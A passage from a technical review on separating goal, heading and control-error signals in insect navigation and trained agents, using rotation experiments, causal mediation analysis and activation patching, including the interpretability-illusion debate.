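The imposed rotations used to estimate an agent's gain also help distinguish signals that look alike while the agent walks straight. A heading, a goal direction and a control error should each respond differently to a sudden rotation.

### What each signal should do

When an agent faces its goal at 0°, an experimenter can put the goal 90° to the agent's left by rotating the agent 90° to the right or by moving the goal 90° to the left. If the agent then turns to face its goal, the signals should respond as follows.

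| Signal | Agent rotated 90° to the right | Goal moved 90° to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Jumps to -90°, then returns to 0° as the agent turns | Stays at 0° until the agent turns, then moves to +90° |
| Goal direction | Stays at 0° | Jumps to +90° and stays there |
| Control error | Jumps to +90°, then decays to 0° as the agent turns | Same |
| Heading command | Follows the error: left until the agent faces its goal | Same |
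| Command copy | Does not change until the agent commands a turn, then follows the command | Same |

Applying both disturbances identifies heading signals and goal signals. It doesn't separate the control error, the command and the command copy from one another, because each disturbance leaves the goal 90° to the left. But if the agent doesn't turn, the error stays at +90° while the command and its copy stay at zero.

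### Rotating the scene around a fly

Mussells Pires and colleagues rotated flies virtually while imaging the EPG compass cells or the FC2 cells. Every two minutes they abruptly moved the bright bar by 90°, which to the fly is equivalent to a sudden turn of its body. They then held the bar still for two seconds, whatever the fly did, so they could measure the bumps before the fly regained control and could undo the rotation.

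During the last second of the hold, the EPG bump was about 90° from its old position on average (14 trials in 5 flies), while the FC2 bump had not measurably moved (17 trials in 7 flies). The FC2 bump's changes in position clustered around 0° (p = 0.0007), which is stronger evidence that it stayed in place than failing to detect a movement in so few trials. The FC2 bump moved quickly at other times, so it was not too slow to follow a jump.

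So the FC2 bump is not a second compass, and its position does not represent a control error or a turn command, because the disturbance should have changed both.

A slow average of past headings would also pass this test. If a signal averaged the fly's heading over the last 30 seconds, two seconds at a heading 90° away would move it by only about 4°. Ruling out such an average requires a case where the goal changes before the heading does. This happened in the plume experiments of Siliciano and colleagues, where the FC2 bump moved toward the plume's edge several seconds before the fly turned, while the EPG bump stayed aligned with the heading.

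### Choosing trials in which the fly returned

The 14 and 17 trials are a small selection, because only 7% of trials met all the conditions Mussells Pires and colleagues set. The jump had to come during a straight stretch of walking, the bar had to land where the fly could see it, and the bump had to be distinct enough to read. The fly also had to return to its old course, with the bar on average within 30° of its earlier position between 5 and 10 seconds after the jump.

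Requiring a return makes sense because a goal signal is predicted to stay still only if the goal does, and a fly that goes back to its old course has probably kept its goal. But the requirement selects trials by what happened after the measurement, which can make the signal appear to stay still more often than it does. Suppose the FC2 bump stayed still on half of all trials and rotated by 90° with the compass on the other half, and the fly returned only when the bump had stayed still. The bump's average movement would then be 0° in the selected trials but 45° across all trials.

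The researchers checked whether their selection of trials explained why the FC2 bump stayed still. When they dropped the requirements for straight walking and a return, 59% of trials qualified and the results were generally the same, so the selection doesn't explain it.

Trials in which the fly doesn't return to its original course could be informative. If the FC2 bump sets the fly's course, the bump should move more often, or further, when the fly settles on a new course than when it returns to the old one. That comparison would link the bump to what the fly does next, whereas an average over all the trials shows only that the bump doesn't move with the jump.

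### Moving the goal in butterflies

A signal that is unaffected by a rotation may represent the goal or anything else that stays fixed in the room. Beetz, Kraus and el Jundi (2023), in *Neural representation of goal direction in the monarch butterfly brain*, addressed this by testing the same cells with both disturbances from the table. They recorded from the central complex, the region that contains the insect compass, in tethered butterflies flying a steady course relative to a spot of light that served as the sun.

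One test moved the light by between 15° and 180° to disturb the compass. The butterflies changed course by 0.91 times the light's movement on average. Another test used small electric shocks to move a butterfly's goal. The butterfly received shocks whenever it flew within 90° of its chosen course, until it adopted another one. Seventeen butterflies changed course by 130° on average.

The researchers measured the heading at which each cell fired most. They classed 13 cells as heading cells because this preferred direction shifted only with the light, 20 as goal cells because it shifted only with the goal, and 19 as steering cells because it shifted with both. According to the predictions in the table, such a steering cell could carry a control error, a command or a command copy.

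One goal cell's preferred direction began to shift during the shocks, before the butterfly changed course. If the cell had encoded a slow average of past headings, its preferred direction would have shifted after the course change.

The goal cells don't behave like a pure setpoint, though. They fired most when the butterfly flew directly away from its goal, and their firing rose before both left and right turns. This resembles a signal of the error's size but not its sign, like that of the fly's PFL2 cells. But if the goal cells signaled the size of the error, their preferred direction should also have shifted when the light moved, because the butterfly's course through the arena moved with the light. The two findings are hard to reconcile, so the cells' role in steering is uncertain.

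### Shifting the compass itself

Moving a bar or a light also changes what the animal sees, and visual motion can trigger a reflex turn. In the experiment described earlier, Rayshubskiy and colleagues avoided this problem by puffing ATP onto PEN1 cells, which help rotate the compass bump and normally carry the fly's turning speed to the EPG cells. The puff makes the bump jump as if the fly had turned, although neither the fly nor the scene has moved. Jumps rarely followed a puff in flies whose PEN1 cells lacked the ATP-sensitive channel.

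The researchers analysed only trials where the bump had been stable beforehand, which suggests the fly was holding a course. In 40% of trials, the fly's turn brought the bump back to its original position. On average, jumps in opposite directions led to turns in opposite directions (18 trials one way and 35 the other, pooled from four flies). The turns typically brought the bump back by the shorter route.

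The DNa02 burst described earlier came just before these turns. The error begins when the bump jumps, but the wait before the turn varied from trial to trial, so a burst just before the turn fits a turn command better than an error signal. The averages could hide a smaller response to the jump itself, because the researchers lined up the trials on the bump's return.

Selecting trials with a return is more of a problem here than in the scene rotations. The fly's own turns move the bump, so after a 90° jump the bump will usually come back only if the fly turns in the correcting direction, whatever caused the turn. A stricter analysis would include every jump and count how often the next large turn was in the correcting direction.

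Since PEN1 cells signal turning speed, the fly might also have reacted to the illusory turn rather than to the resulting difference between heading and goal. The variable delay makes a simple reflex less likely. A better check would be to repeat the experiment with the fly already off course. If a jump then moved the bump toward the goal, the fly should not counter-turn if it steers by the difference between heading and goal, but should if it opposes the apparent rotation.

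### Jumps the fly doesn't correct

Flies leave many jumps uncorrected, and these trials can show where the signal is lost. If an error signal responds fully but the fly doesn't turn, the block must lie between the signal and the legs. A weaker response would mean the signal or its inputs have changed.

Westeinde and colleagues recorded from PFL2 and PFL3 cells with electrodes while the scene jumped by 180°. They compared jumps that the fly corrected after holding a steady heading with jumps that it didn't correct after holding a less steady one. They measured steadiness by treating each heading as an arrow of length 1 and averaging the arrows. The average has length 1 if the heading never changes and 0 if the headings spread evenly around the circle. They used 0.88 as the cutoff between steady and less steady headings.

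A jump can raise or lower a cell's voltage, depending on which heading the cell prefers, so the researchers compared the variance of the voltage changes rather than their average. The variance was larger for corrected jumps than for uncorrected ones in both PFL2 cells (31 corrected and 27 uncorrected, p = 0.014) and PFL3 cells (60 and 17, p = 0.028). They also checked that the corrected jumps hadn't moved the heading further relative to the cells' preferred directions.

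They conclude that the fly's brain scales the inputs to these cells up when the fly is steering toward a goal and down when it isn't. This is plausible, and it would mean that the loss occurs at or before the PFL cells. But the groups differ both in whether the fly corrected the jump and in how steadily it had been walking. An alert fly might walk steadily, correct more jumps and have stronger responses in many cells, even if the PFL response didn't contribute to the correction.

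Comparing corrected with uncorrected jumps among steady flies only would be more convincing. The published comparison leaves out 218 of the 276 PFL2 jumps and 271 of the 348 PFL3 jumps, and the excluded jumps would include the ones needed for the steady-fly comparison.

### The test for the controlled variable

All these experiments assume that the animal is trying to hold a heading. William Powers's perceptual control theory treats behaviour as a way of keeping perceived quantities at desired values. Its test for the controlled variable checks such assumptions by identifying which quantity the animal is controlling.

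The researcher picks a candidate variable and predicts how far a disturbance would move it if the agent did nothing. They then apply the disturbance and measure how far the variable moves. If it moves much less than predicted, and the agent's actions account for the difference, the agent is probably controlling that variable or something closely tied to it. The researcher repeats the test with other candidates to find the one the agent protects best from disturbance.

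Suppose a fly walks at a fixed angle to both a bar and a steady wind. The experimenter moves the bar by 40°, and the fly turns 38° in the same direction. Without the turn, the fly's angle to the bar would have changed by 40° and its angle to the wind would have stayed the same. With the turn, the angle to the bar changed by only 2° and the angle to the wind by 38°, so the fly is controlling its angle to the bar.

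The psychologist Richard Marken built computer demonstrations on this principle. A person moves a mouse to steer one of several objects on a screen, while the program adds a different disturbance to each. Every object moves with the mouse, but the person cancels the disturbance to only one. The program can therefore identify the object the person means to steer.

Weisman and colleagues' flies passed the same kind of test by repeatedly undoing imposed rotations. This is good evidence about the behaviour, but little evidence about the signal inside the animal. A fly could hold its angle to a bar by comparing a compass with a stored goal direction, or by turning until the bar falls on the same part of its eye as before. Moving the bar gives the same result in both cases. Researchers might also decode a goal direction from cells that neither method uses.

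The compass-shift experiment applies the test to an internal variable, which can teach researchers more. The fly was on course when its bump jumped. In some trials, the fly then made a turn that returned the bump to its earlier position but took the fly off its true course. If the turn was a response to the jump, the fly was controlling its compass reading rather than its actual heading. This places the compass inside the steering loop, but it doesn't identify the cells that compute the difference between heading and goal.

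### Control error or planned turn?

At the start of a turn, the planned turn can be exactly as large as the control error. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what the signal depends on and how it changes during the turn.

A control error depends only on the difference between goal direction and heading. The signal should therefore be the same for a goal direction of 90° with a heading of 60° as for a goal direction of -100° with a heading of -130°, because the difference is +30° in both cases. Researchers can test this by predicting the signal from this difference alone, then checking whether adding the heading or the goal direction improves the prediction on held-out data. The left-right difference over the whole PFL3 population should pass this test, although a single PFL3 cell fails it because it responds best to a particular heading and a particular goal.

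The signal should also be zero when the fly faces its goal. In the model of Mussells Pires and colleagues, the total activity of the left and right PFL3 cells is equal at that heading, although the left and right cells within a column are not always equally active. The heading at which the model's turning signal reached zero matched the goal on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06° across all goal directions. This accuracy comes from symmetries in the wiring. Researchers can't measure the match this exactly in recordings from real flies, partly because they usually infer the goal from the fly's average heading.

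A turn planned in advance from the same difference would also pass both checks when it starts. Disturbing the agent mid-turn can distinguish a planned turn from one steered by the current error. Suppose an agent turns in steps of 10° toward a goal 90° to its left. After four steps, the goal is 50° to the left, and the experimenter rotates the agent another 30° to the left, which leaves 20°. An agent that steers by its error takes two more steps and stops on target. An agent following a planned turn takes the remaining five steps and ends 30° past the goal. Inside the agent, the control error falls from 50° to 20° at the disturbance, while the rest of the planned turn stays at 50°.

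In the PFL3 recordings, the turn followed the heading error by about 300 ms, so even a fly that steers by its error would continue its old turn for about that long after a disturbance. This test is therefore informative only for turns that last much longer. An agent may also follow one pre-set turn with another that corrects the overshoot, so researchers need to score the original turn separately.

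In virtual reality, an experimenter can disturb the whole turn by changing how far the scene moves for each degree the fly turns. In the experiments by Westeinde and colleagues, the scene already rotated only 0.7° for each degree a fly turned the ball. After a 90° jump, a fly had to turn the ball 129° to get back on course. A pre-set turn of 90° would have moved the scene 63° and left the fly 27° off.

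The comparison of corrected and uncorrected jumps can't distinguish these outcomes, because a 90° jump counts as corrected if the fly comes within 30° of its old heading. For a 180° jump the limit was 60°, and a pre-set turn would leave the fly 54° off, so it would also count as corrected. The flies also had at least 15 minutes to get used to the ratio before recording began. A much better test would change the ratio unpredictably at each jump and measure exactly where the first turn ends.

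### Scanning ants

Some insects may use both a control error and pre-set turns. When desert ants stop to look around, the pauses between their quick rotations typically last 50 to 150 ms. In Freas and Wystrach's model, the goal signal and the left-right oscillator keep running while the ant stands still, and their combined drive builds up. When it crosses a threshold, the ant turns by an amount set by the accumulated drive. The goal bearing therefore affects each turn before it starts, but a disturbance during a turn could affect only the next one.

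Videos of real ants fit several predictions of this model. The ants paused longest before reversing direction, as expected if the drive has to build up again on the other side. The model also predicts smaller turns after longer pauses, because a weak drive takes longer to reach the threshold, and the opposite trend among the shortest pauses. Freas and Wystrach found both trends in the ants, but both were weak. Pause length explained about 4% of the variation in turn size for the shortest quarter of pauses and less than 1% for the rest.

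Experienced ants made larger turns than inexperienced ones but didn't stray as far from the goal before they first reversed. A stronger goal signal produces both effects in the model. However, the videos of experienced ants date from 2010 and those of inexperienced ants from 2023 and 2024, so experience may not be the only difference between the groups.

Ants occasionally rotate through a full circle without reversing. The ant first turns away from its goal, but once it has passed the point where it faces directly away, the same rotation turns it back toward the goal. The ants appear to speed up in this second half of the circle. That would make sense if the ant uses an updated goal bearing for each turn, but not if it plans the whole circle in advance. However, full circles were too rare for a statistical test.

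These observations suggest that ants update the error between turns. They don't show whether an ant can adjust a turn already under way, because Freas and Wystrach didn't disturb the ants. An experimenter could test this by rotating an ant on a small turntable. Rotating the ant during a pause should change the next turn whether or not turns are pre-set. Rotating it during a turn should change that turn only if the ant steers continuously, although a very short turn may end before the ant can react.

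### Running the tests on a trained agent

Simulated agents make these tests much easier. An experimenter can save the state of the world and the network mid-episode, then run two copies from that point with the same random numbers, rotating only one of them. Any difference between the two copies' signals comes from the rotation, and the undisturbed copy shows the course the agent would have taken. The experimenter can therefore keep every trial, including those in which the agent never returns. Comparing the two headings 20 steps later shows how much of the rotation the agent has undone, which is the test for the controlled variable.

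The agent described earlier searches for the place shown in a picture and turns 10° at a time. When the rotated view reaches the network, a decoded heading and a decoded goal bearing should change at that step, but a decoded goal direction should not. The network also receives its previous action as an input. At that step, the input is still the action from before the rotation, so a record of the last action can't change in response until the next step. A planned action can change at the same step as the error, so separating those two requires a disturbance mid-turn.

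The experimenter can also override an action. Suppose the goal is to the left and the agent chooses a left turn, but the simulator turns it right. The goal bearing grows by 10° instead of shrinking by 10°, while a copy of the chosen action is still "left". The experimenter must then give the network either the chosen action or the executed one as its "previous action". Running both versions shows whether a decoded signal depends on the view or on that input.

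The experimenter moves the goal by replacing the goal picture and leaving the view unchanged. This doesn't work for agents that receive their goal only at the start of an episode, like the one in *Advantage-Driven Explicit Memory for Social Navigation*. For these agents, the experimenter can start two episodes with different goals and force the same actions in both. Heading, position and past actions then match exactly, so any difference in the hidden state comes from the goal.

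A rotated view may be unlike anything in the data used to fit the decoder, so the decoded signal may change only because the decoder has failed. Fitting the decoder on episodes that include random rotations, and testing it on rotations of other sizes, makes this less likely.

The agent itself may fail for the same reason. If it was never rotated during training, it may not recover from a 90° jump, even though it steers by a control error when it is 10° off course. Experimenters should therefore start with rotations of 10° or 20°, which the agent's own random actions already produce, and increase them until it stops correcting.

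## How much of the goal's effect on turning passes through the signal?

When an experimenter moves a goal to the left, a decoded goal signal usually shifts left and the agent usually turns left. The goal may affect the turn through that signal, through other routes inside the agent, or both. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of the effect passes through each route. Here, the cause $X$ is the goal's location, the outcome $Y$ is the turn, and the mediator $M$, an intermediate variable that may carry the effect, is the decoded signal.

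### Total, direct and mediated effects

Let $x_0$ be the goal's original location and $x_1$ its new one. $M(x_0)$ is the value the signal takes when the goal is at $x_0$, and $Y(x, m)$ is the turn the agent makes when the goal is at $x$ and the signal has the value $m$. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines three effects:

$$\text{total} = Y(x_1, M(x_1)) - Y(x_0, M(x_0)),$$

$$\text{natural direct} = Y(x_1, M(x_0)) - Y(x_0, M(x_0)),$$

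$$\text{natural indirect} = Y(x_0, M(x_1)) - Y(x_0, M(x_0)).$$

The total effect is the change in the turn when the goal moves and the signal changes with it. The direct effect is the change when the goal moves but the experimenter holds the signal at its old value. The indirect, or mediated, effect is the change when the goal stays put but the experimenter sets the signal to the value it would have had if the goal had moved. When researchers average each effect over many episodes, they should count turns toward the new location as positive so that the effects of leftward and rightward moves don't cancel.

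"Natural" means that the signal keeps the value it would have taken in that episode. A controlled direct effect instead fixes the signal at one chosen value in every episode, so it can differ from the natural direct effect. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the patient would take no aspirin if untreated. If a doctor gave the patient aspirin with or without the treatment, the treatment would help, so the controlled direct effect is not zero. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding other variables constant can't block the direct route.

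### A worked example

Suppose moving the goal changes the average turn by 20°, moving only the signal changes it by 15°, and moving the goal while holding the signal fixed changes it by 8°.

| | Signal for the old location | Signal for the new location |
|---|---|---|
| Goal at the old location | 0° | 15° |
| Goal at the new location | 8° | 20° |

The mediated effect of 15° and the direct effect of 8° add up to 23°, which is more than the total effect of 20°. The difference is the interaction, 20° - 15° - 8° = -3°. A negative interaction means that the two routes together have less effect than the sum of their separate effects. A limit on turning speed could cause this, because the second route can add less once the first is active.

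The interaction also means that the share mediated depends on how it is defined. One definition is the share of the effect that the signal produces alone, which is 15° of the 20°, or 75%. Another is the share lost when the signal is held. The effect then falls from 20° to 8°, a loss of 60%. The two figures agree only if the interaction is zero, so reporting all four turns is safer than reporting a single percentage.

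Pearl proves that the total effect equals the mediated effect minus the direct effect of moving the goal back. In the example, moving the goal back while the signal keeps its new value changes the turn from 20° to 15°, a direct effect of -5°. The mediated effect is 15°, so the total effect is 15° - (-5°) = 20°. In a linear system, moving the goal back has an equal and opposite direct effect to the original move, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and mediated effects.

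The terminology is inconsistent. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined the direct effect in 1992 and called it "pure", and Pearl later renamed it "natural". Under the definitions in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), the 15° is the pure indirect effect and the 12° is the natural indirect effect, but in Pearl's terms the 15° is the natural indirect effect. Readers therefore need to check which two runs the researchers compared when they report a "natural indirect effect".

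### Estimating the share from recordings

Nobody can put a fly back into the same moment and try a different goal. Researchers who have only recordings must estimate what would have happened from other episodes. In the simplest case, with no common causes to adjust for, Pearl's formula for the mediated effect is

$$\sum_m E(Y \mid x_0, m)\,\big[P(m \mid x_1) - P(m \mid x_0)\big].$$

The estimate of the goal's effect through the signal weights the average turn at each signal value, measured while the goal is at its old location, by how much more often that value occurs with the goal at the new location than at the old one.

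This estimate requires strong assumptions. In *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) call their version sequential ignorability. First, among episodes that match on everything measured beforehand, the goal's location must be as good as random. Second, among those that also share a goal location, the signal's value must be as good as random.

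Randomising the goal guarantees the first part but not the second. Imai and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which 136 students watched a newscast that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The original researchers wanted to know whether the newscast changed the students' tolerance of the rally by changing their concern for public order. They randomised the newscast but not the concern, and a student's political ideology could affect both concern and tolerance. Similarly, a fly's alertness could strengthen the goal signal and separately speed up turns.

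Researchers cannot directly test the second assumption, even in a randomised experiment. Imai and colleagues therefore recommend a sensitivity analysis, which checks whether the conclusion would still hold if an unmeasured variable affected both the mediator and the outcome.

Navigation violates the assumption, and better measurement doesn't fix this. When the goal moves and the agent turns toward it, the agent's new heading affects both the next signal and the next turn. Moving the goal has therefore changed a common cause of signal and turn. Heading distorts the estimate if researchers don't adjust for it, but adjusting for it removes part of the effect they want to measure. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) cites a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that, in most settings, a common cause of this kind makes the natural effects impossible to estimate.

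Analysing only the first turn after the goal moves avoids this problem with heading, which has not yet had time to change. But other variables, such as walking speed, may change sooner. If a fly slows down when its goal moves, the slowing could affect FC2 activity and the turn separately.

The recordings must also include each signal value at both goal locations, which is unlikely if the signal follows the goal closely. For example, the signal's value for a goal 90° to the left would almost never occur while the goal is straight ahead. With few or no examples of this combination, any estimate of $Y(x_0, M(x_1))$ depends on extrapolation.

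### Decoder noise makes a mediated effect look direct

Researchers never observe the signal itself, only a decoder's estimate of it. Suppose the signal carries the whole effect:

$$M = X + e, \qquad Y = M, \qquad W = M + w.$$

Here $e$ is natural variation in the signal, $W$ is the decoded value and $w$ is the decoder's error. $X$, $e$ and $w$ are independent and each has a variance of 1.

A standard analysis regresses the turn on both the goal's location and the decoded signal. At any one goal location, the turn varies only because of $e$, while the decoded signal varies because of both $e$ and $w$. Their covariance is 1 and the variance of the decoded signal is 2, so the coefficient on the decoded signal is one half. Moving the goal by one unit shifts the decoded signal by one unit, which accounts for half a unit of turn. The regression wrongly attributes the other half to a direct effect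 of the goal on the turn.

In general, the apparent share mediated is

$$\frac{\operatorname{var}(e)}{\operatorname{var}(e) + \operatorname{var}(w)}.$$

The bias grows as the signal tracks the goal more closely. If the variance of $e$ falls to 0.1 and the decoder stays the same, the estimated share drops to 9%, even though the goal's entire effect on turning still passes through the signal.

Researchers can correct for this noise by fitting two decoders to separate groups of cells, if the decoders' errors are independent. At a fixed goal location, they divide the covariance of the turn and one decoded signal by the covariance of the two decoded signals. In the example, this gives a slope of 1, so the signal fully mediates the goal's effect on turning. The decoder's ordinary test error can't be used instead, because a decoder fitted to the goal's location has an error of $e + w$, and the correction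 requires $w$ alone.

A command copy can produce exactly the same joint distribution. This happens if the goal drives the turn directly, so that $Y = X + e$, and the decoder reads a copy of the command with some error, so that $W = Y + w$. The regression again gives a mediated share of half, although the signal now contributes nothing to the turn, and correcting for noise would raise that share to 100%. Mediation analysis of recordings therefore can't tell an upstream signal from a command copy, and researchers would need timing or an intervention to do so.

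### Activation patching

In an artificial network, researchers can rerun the same moment and set the signal themselves. Activation patching does this by copying activity from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, gives an example in which a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" in one run and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" in another. A third run repeats the Colosseum sentence with one piece of activity copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", that activity was enough to change it.

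For a navigating agent, the experimenter starts two matched runs from the same saved moment, as in the disturbance tests. One run has the goal at the old location, and the other has it at the new location. The experimenter then repeats each run using the signal from the other. These four runs fill in the table from the worked example.

The best outcome to compare is the relative probability of left and right turns before the network samples an action, such as the log of the ratio between them. Sampling adds randomness, and the most probable action may stay the same even when the probabilities shift a great deal.

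Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that researchers get different answers depending on which run they patch. If the new-goal run counts as the normal one, "denoising" inserts the new-goal signal into the other run and measures the 15°. "Noising" replaces the signal in the normal run and measures the 12°. Noising is the current default. In language models, the two methods sometimes ranked attention heads (components that move information between words) very differently, with a rank correlation as low as 0.10.

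The disagreement is smaller when the two inputs are more alike. In 2020, Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis to study gender bias in language models. They swapped a single pronoun, and the two kinds of effect were almost equal. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain this with a formula in which the interaction grows with the product of the change in the patched component and the change in everything that bypasses it, so small goal movements should give clearer answers. Halving the movement in the worked example would shrink the separate effects to about 7.5° and 4°, but the interaction to about -0.75°. The two shares would then be 70% and 63% instead of 75% and 60%.

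### Patching only the decoded direction

Replacing an agent's whole hidden state also replaces its record of past actions and everything else that differs between the runs. To test the decoded signal alone, the experimenter changes only the part of the state that the decoder reads. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the formula for a single direction $v$ of length 1:

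$$h' = h_0 + (v \cdot h_1 - v \cdot h_0)\,v,$$

where $h_0$ is the state in the run that receives the patch, $h_1$ the state in the other run and $h'$ the patched state. Everything at right angles to $v$ stays as it was.

A decoded angle needs two such directions, one for the sine and one for the cosine, and the experimenter has to patch both. A goal at 0° has a cosine of 1 and a sine of 0, while a goal at 90° has a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. Copying only the sine from the 90° case into the 0° case makes both values 1. The decoded angle would then be 45°, with a strength of 1.41, which no real goal direction produces.

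The patch can last for one step or for the whole episode. An agent that receives a picture of its goal at every step may recompute the signal immediately, so a one-step patch might change only one action. An agent that receives its goal only at the start may keep the patched value, or restore the old one from a copy elsewhere in its state.

Patching at every step is harder if the signal is a goal bearing, because the bearing depends on the agent's own turns. Suppose the new goal starts 60° to the left, and after a few steps the agent in the new-goal run has turned 30° left while the patched agent has turned 10° left. The bearing recorded from the new-goal run is now 30°, but the patched agent needs 50°. The experimenter can force the same actions in both runs and compare only the preferences, or calculate the correct bearing at each step.

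As a control, patching the signal between two runs with the same goal should change nothing, and neither should patching in the signal from a run in which only an irrelevant object moved. Patching along random directions shows how much any change of that size disturbs the agent, but the experimenter has to scale the change up to match the real patch. In a state of 1,000 units, a random direction typically captures only about a thousandth of the squared difference between two runs, so an unscaled patch along it will seem harmless. A better comparison is a direction along which the activity naturally varies as much as it does along the signal's direction, such as one that encodes the distance to a wall.

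### Backup copies and opposing routes

*PatchLens* concludes from an unchanged output that the network encoded the relevant information elsewhere. That is too strong, because the patched signal may have a backup. Suppose an agent holds two copies of its goal signal, and moving the goal changes both from 0° to 20°. The experimenter patches one copy. The result depends on how the agent combines them:

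| The turn follows | Patching one copy | Moving the goal with that copy held | Interaction | Share by the first definition | Share by the second definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the copies | 10° | 10° | 0° | 50% | 50% |
| The larger copy | 20° | 20° | -20° | 100% | 0% |
| The smaller copy | 0° | 0° | +20° | 0% | 100% |

An experimenter who ran only one of the two tests could conclude that a copy of the signal carries all of the goal's effect on turning or none of it. Backup copies could explain why Arghal and colleagues saw no change in their language model's moves when they patched single layers, and the fly's parallel steering cells could hide an effect in the same way.

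Something close to the second row occurs in the language model GPT-2 small. The model has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The right answer is "Mary", and Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the log odds of the right name over the wrong one. One attention head copies the right name to the output. Inserting its normal activity into a run on an altered sentence raised the log odds by 2.58, but replacing its activity in the normal run lowered them by only 0.29. Replacing another head's activity in the normal run had an effect of 0.05, which rose to 0.31 after the researchers disabled the main name-copying heads.

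Routes can also oppose each other. In the same model, replacing the activity of all 144 heads lowered the preference by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by about 4.8. The other heads strengthen the preference while the circuit works, but push toward the wrong name when the circuit fails.

The percentage of the goal's effect that passes through the signal is hard to interpret when routes oppose each other. If a goal signal turns an agent 20° to the left and an obstacle-avoiding route turns it 15° to the right, the total effect is 5° to the left and the share mediated by the signal is 400%. If the routes cancel exactly, the total is zero and the share is undefined, even though the signal has a large effect. Reporting each route's effect in degrees avoids this problem.

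Experimenters have to patch signals together as well as separately to find backups and opposing routes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one site at a time generally can't reveal whether changing one component would alter another's effect. They propose measuring the turn or other output in four states: neither site changed, each changed while the other is held fixed, and both changed.

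They tried this on the name task with pairs of heads in which the earlier head normally influences the later one. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by 2.6% of its typical size in the median run, although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17%. The large interaction for the name-copying head is compatible with this result because it measured how that head's effect depends on the rest of the model, rather than on one other head. A repeat on 24 new prompts also found small interactions, but the comparison with unrelated heads failed because most of their interactions were too close to the computer's rounding error.

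Kadu and colleagues recommend choosing criteria before looking at the results, recording the internal states that each patch produces, and measuring rounding error by repeating the runs in different batches. A navigation study could apply the four-state test to the goal direction and the goal bearing. If changing the goal direction shifts the turn, but not while the experimenter holds the bearing at its old value, the goal direction acts through the bearing.

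### Unnatural activity

A patch can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. If a network stores its heading, goal direction and goal bearing, and the experimenter changes only the bearing, the three are no longer consistent. The network's response may then be weak evidence of how it normally steers.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested three common kinds of intervention, and all of them moved activity away from its natural range. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect the later layers, but others activate parts of the network that are normally silent. In one of two cases in a small network that Grant and colleagues built by hand, a patch changed the answer as intended only by switching on a unit that no natural input for that answer activates.

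A patch may also look harmless in one situation but cause an unexpected action in another. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the patched activity departs from normal and testing the patch in many contexts, which for a navigating agent would mean different headings, positions and distances from walls. They also warn that keeping activity close to its natural range reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

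### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov and colleagues describe a more specific problem with patching a single direction. They built a network with three hidden units that turns an input $x$ into the state $(x, 0, x)$. The network adds twice the second unit to the third, so its output always equals $x$. The third unit carries the signal. The first has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

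Suppose the network runs on an input of 1, and the experimenter patches in activity from a run on 5. Replacing the third unit gives the state $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5. Patching along an equal mixture of the first two units gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is also $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The first unit differs between the runs, and patching along the mixture adds part of this difference to the second unit, which changes the output. A researcher could conclude that the mixture carries the signal, although neither of its units contributes to the output in a normal run.

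Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. They searched one layer for the direction that best reversed the model's choice of name when patched. Patching it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but only 13.5% after they dropped the part of the direction that has no connection to the output. Replacing the whole layer's activity increased the preference by 8%. They call the direction's apparent success an interpretability illusion.

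Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They think such directions reflect how networks spread information over many units. The patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. The preference measure can also mislead, because a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half of the preference without changing the prediction. In a second experiment, on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction is unlikely to work for other pairs.

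Wu and colleagues' main technical argument is that the test for illusions would reject even the third unit of the small network. They drop the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, patch along the rest, and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and they leave the remaining direction shorter than that. They expect that correcting the length would make the loss larger, but it restores the full output of 5. The test therefore accepts the third unit. It also accepts the misleading mixture, because the third unit and the mixture have the same direction once the part that doesn't affect the output is dropped. The small network therefore shows how a misleading patch can work, but it doesn't show that this test can detect one.

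Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their language model results might instead mean the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel. Their best evidence against this is that they could still find an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, and that direction can't reflect anything the layer learned.

Both groups found the information about the names' positions in the residual stream, the main channel that the model's layers read from and add to. Patching one direction there changed the predicted name in 74.8% of cases for Makelov and colleagues and about 70% for Wu and colleagues. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching at bottlenecks like this, which all the relevant information has to pass through, and also checking a direction by other means. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025)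 follows this advice and also chooses groups of directions that vary almost independently, so that combining them across runs is less likely to create unnatural activity.

In a recurrent agent, everything the agent remembers passes through the complete hidden state. A decoder fitted only to read the goal should also be less prone to the problem than a direction that researchers selected for its effect on behaviour. The experimenter can still compare the effects of patching the decoded direction, the part of it that the policy's weights can read, and the whole hidden state. If only patching the decoded direction changes the turn, the result is suspect.

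### A mediated effect doesn't identify a control error

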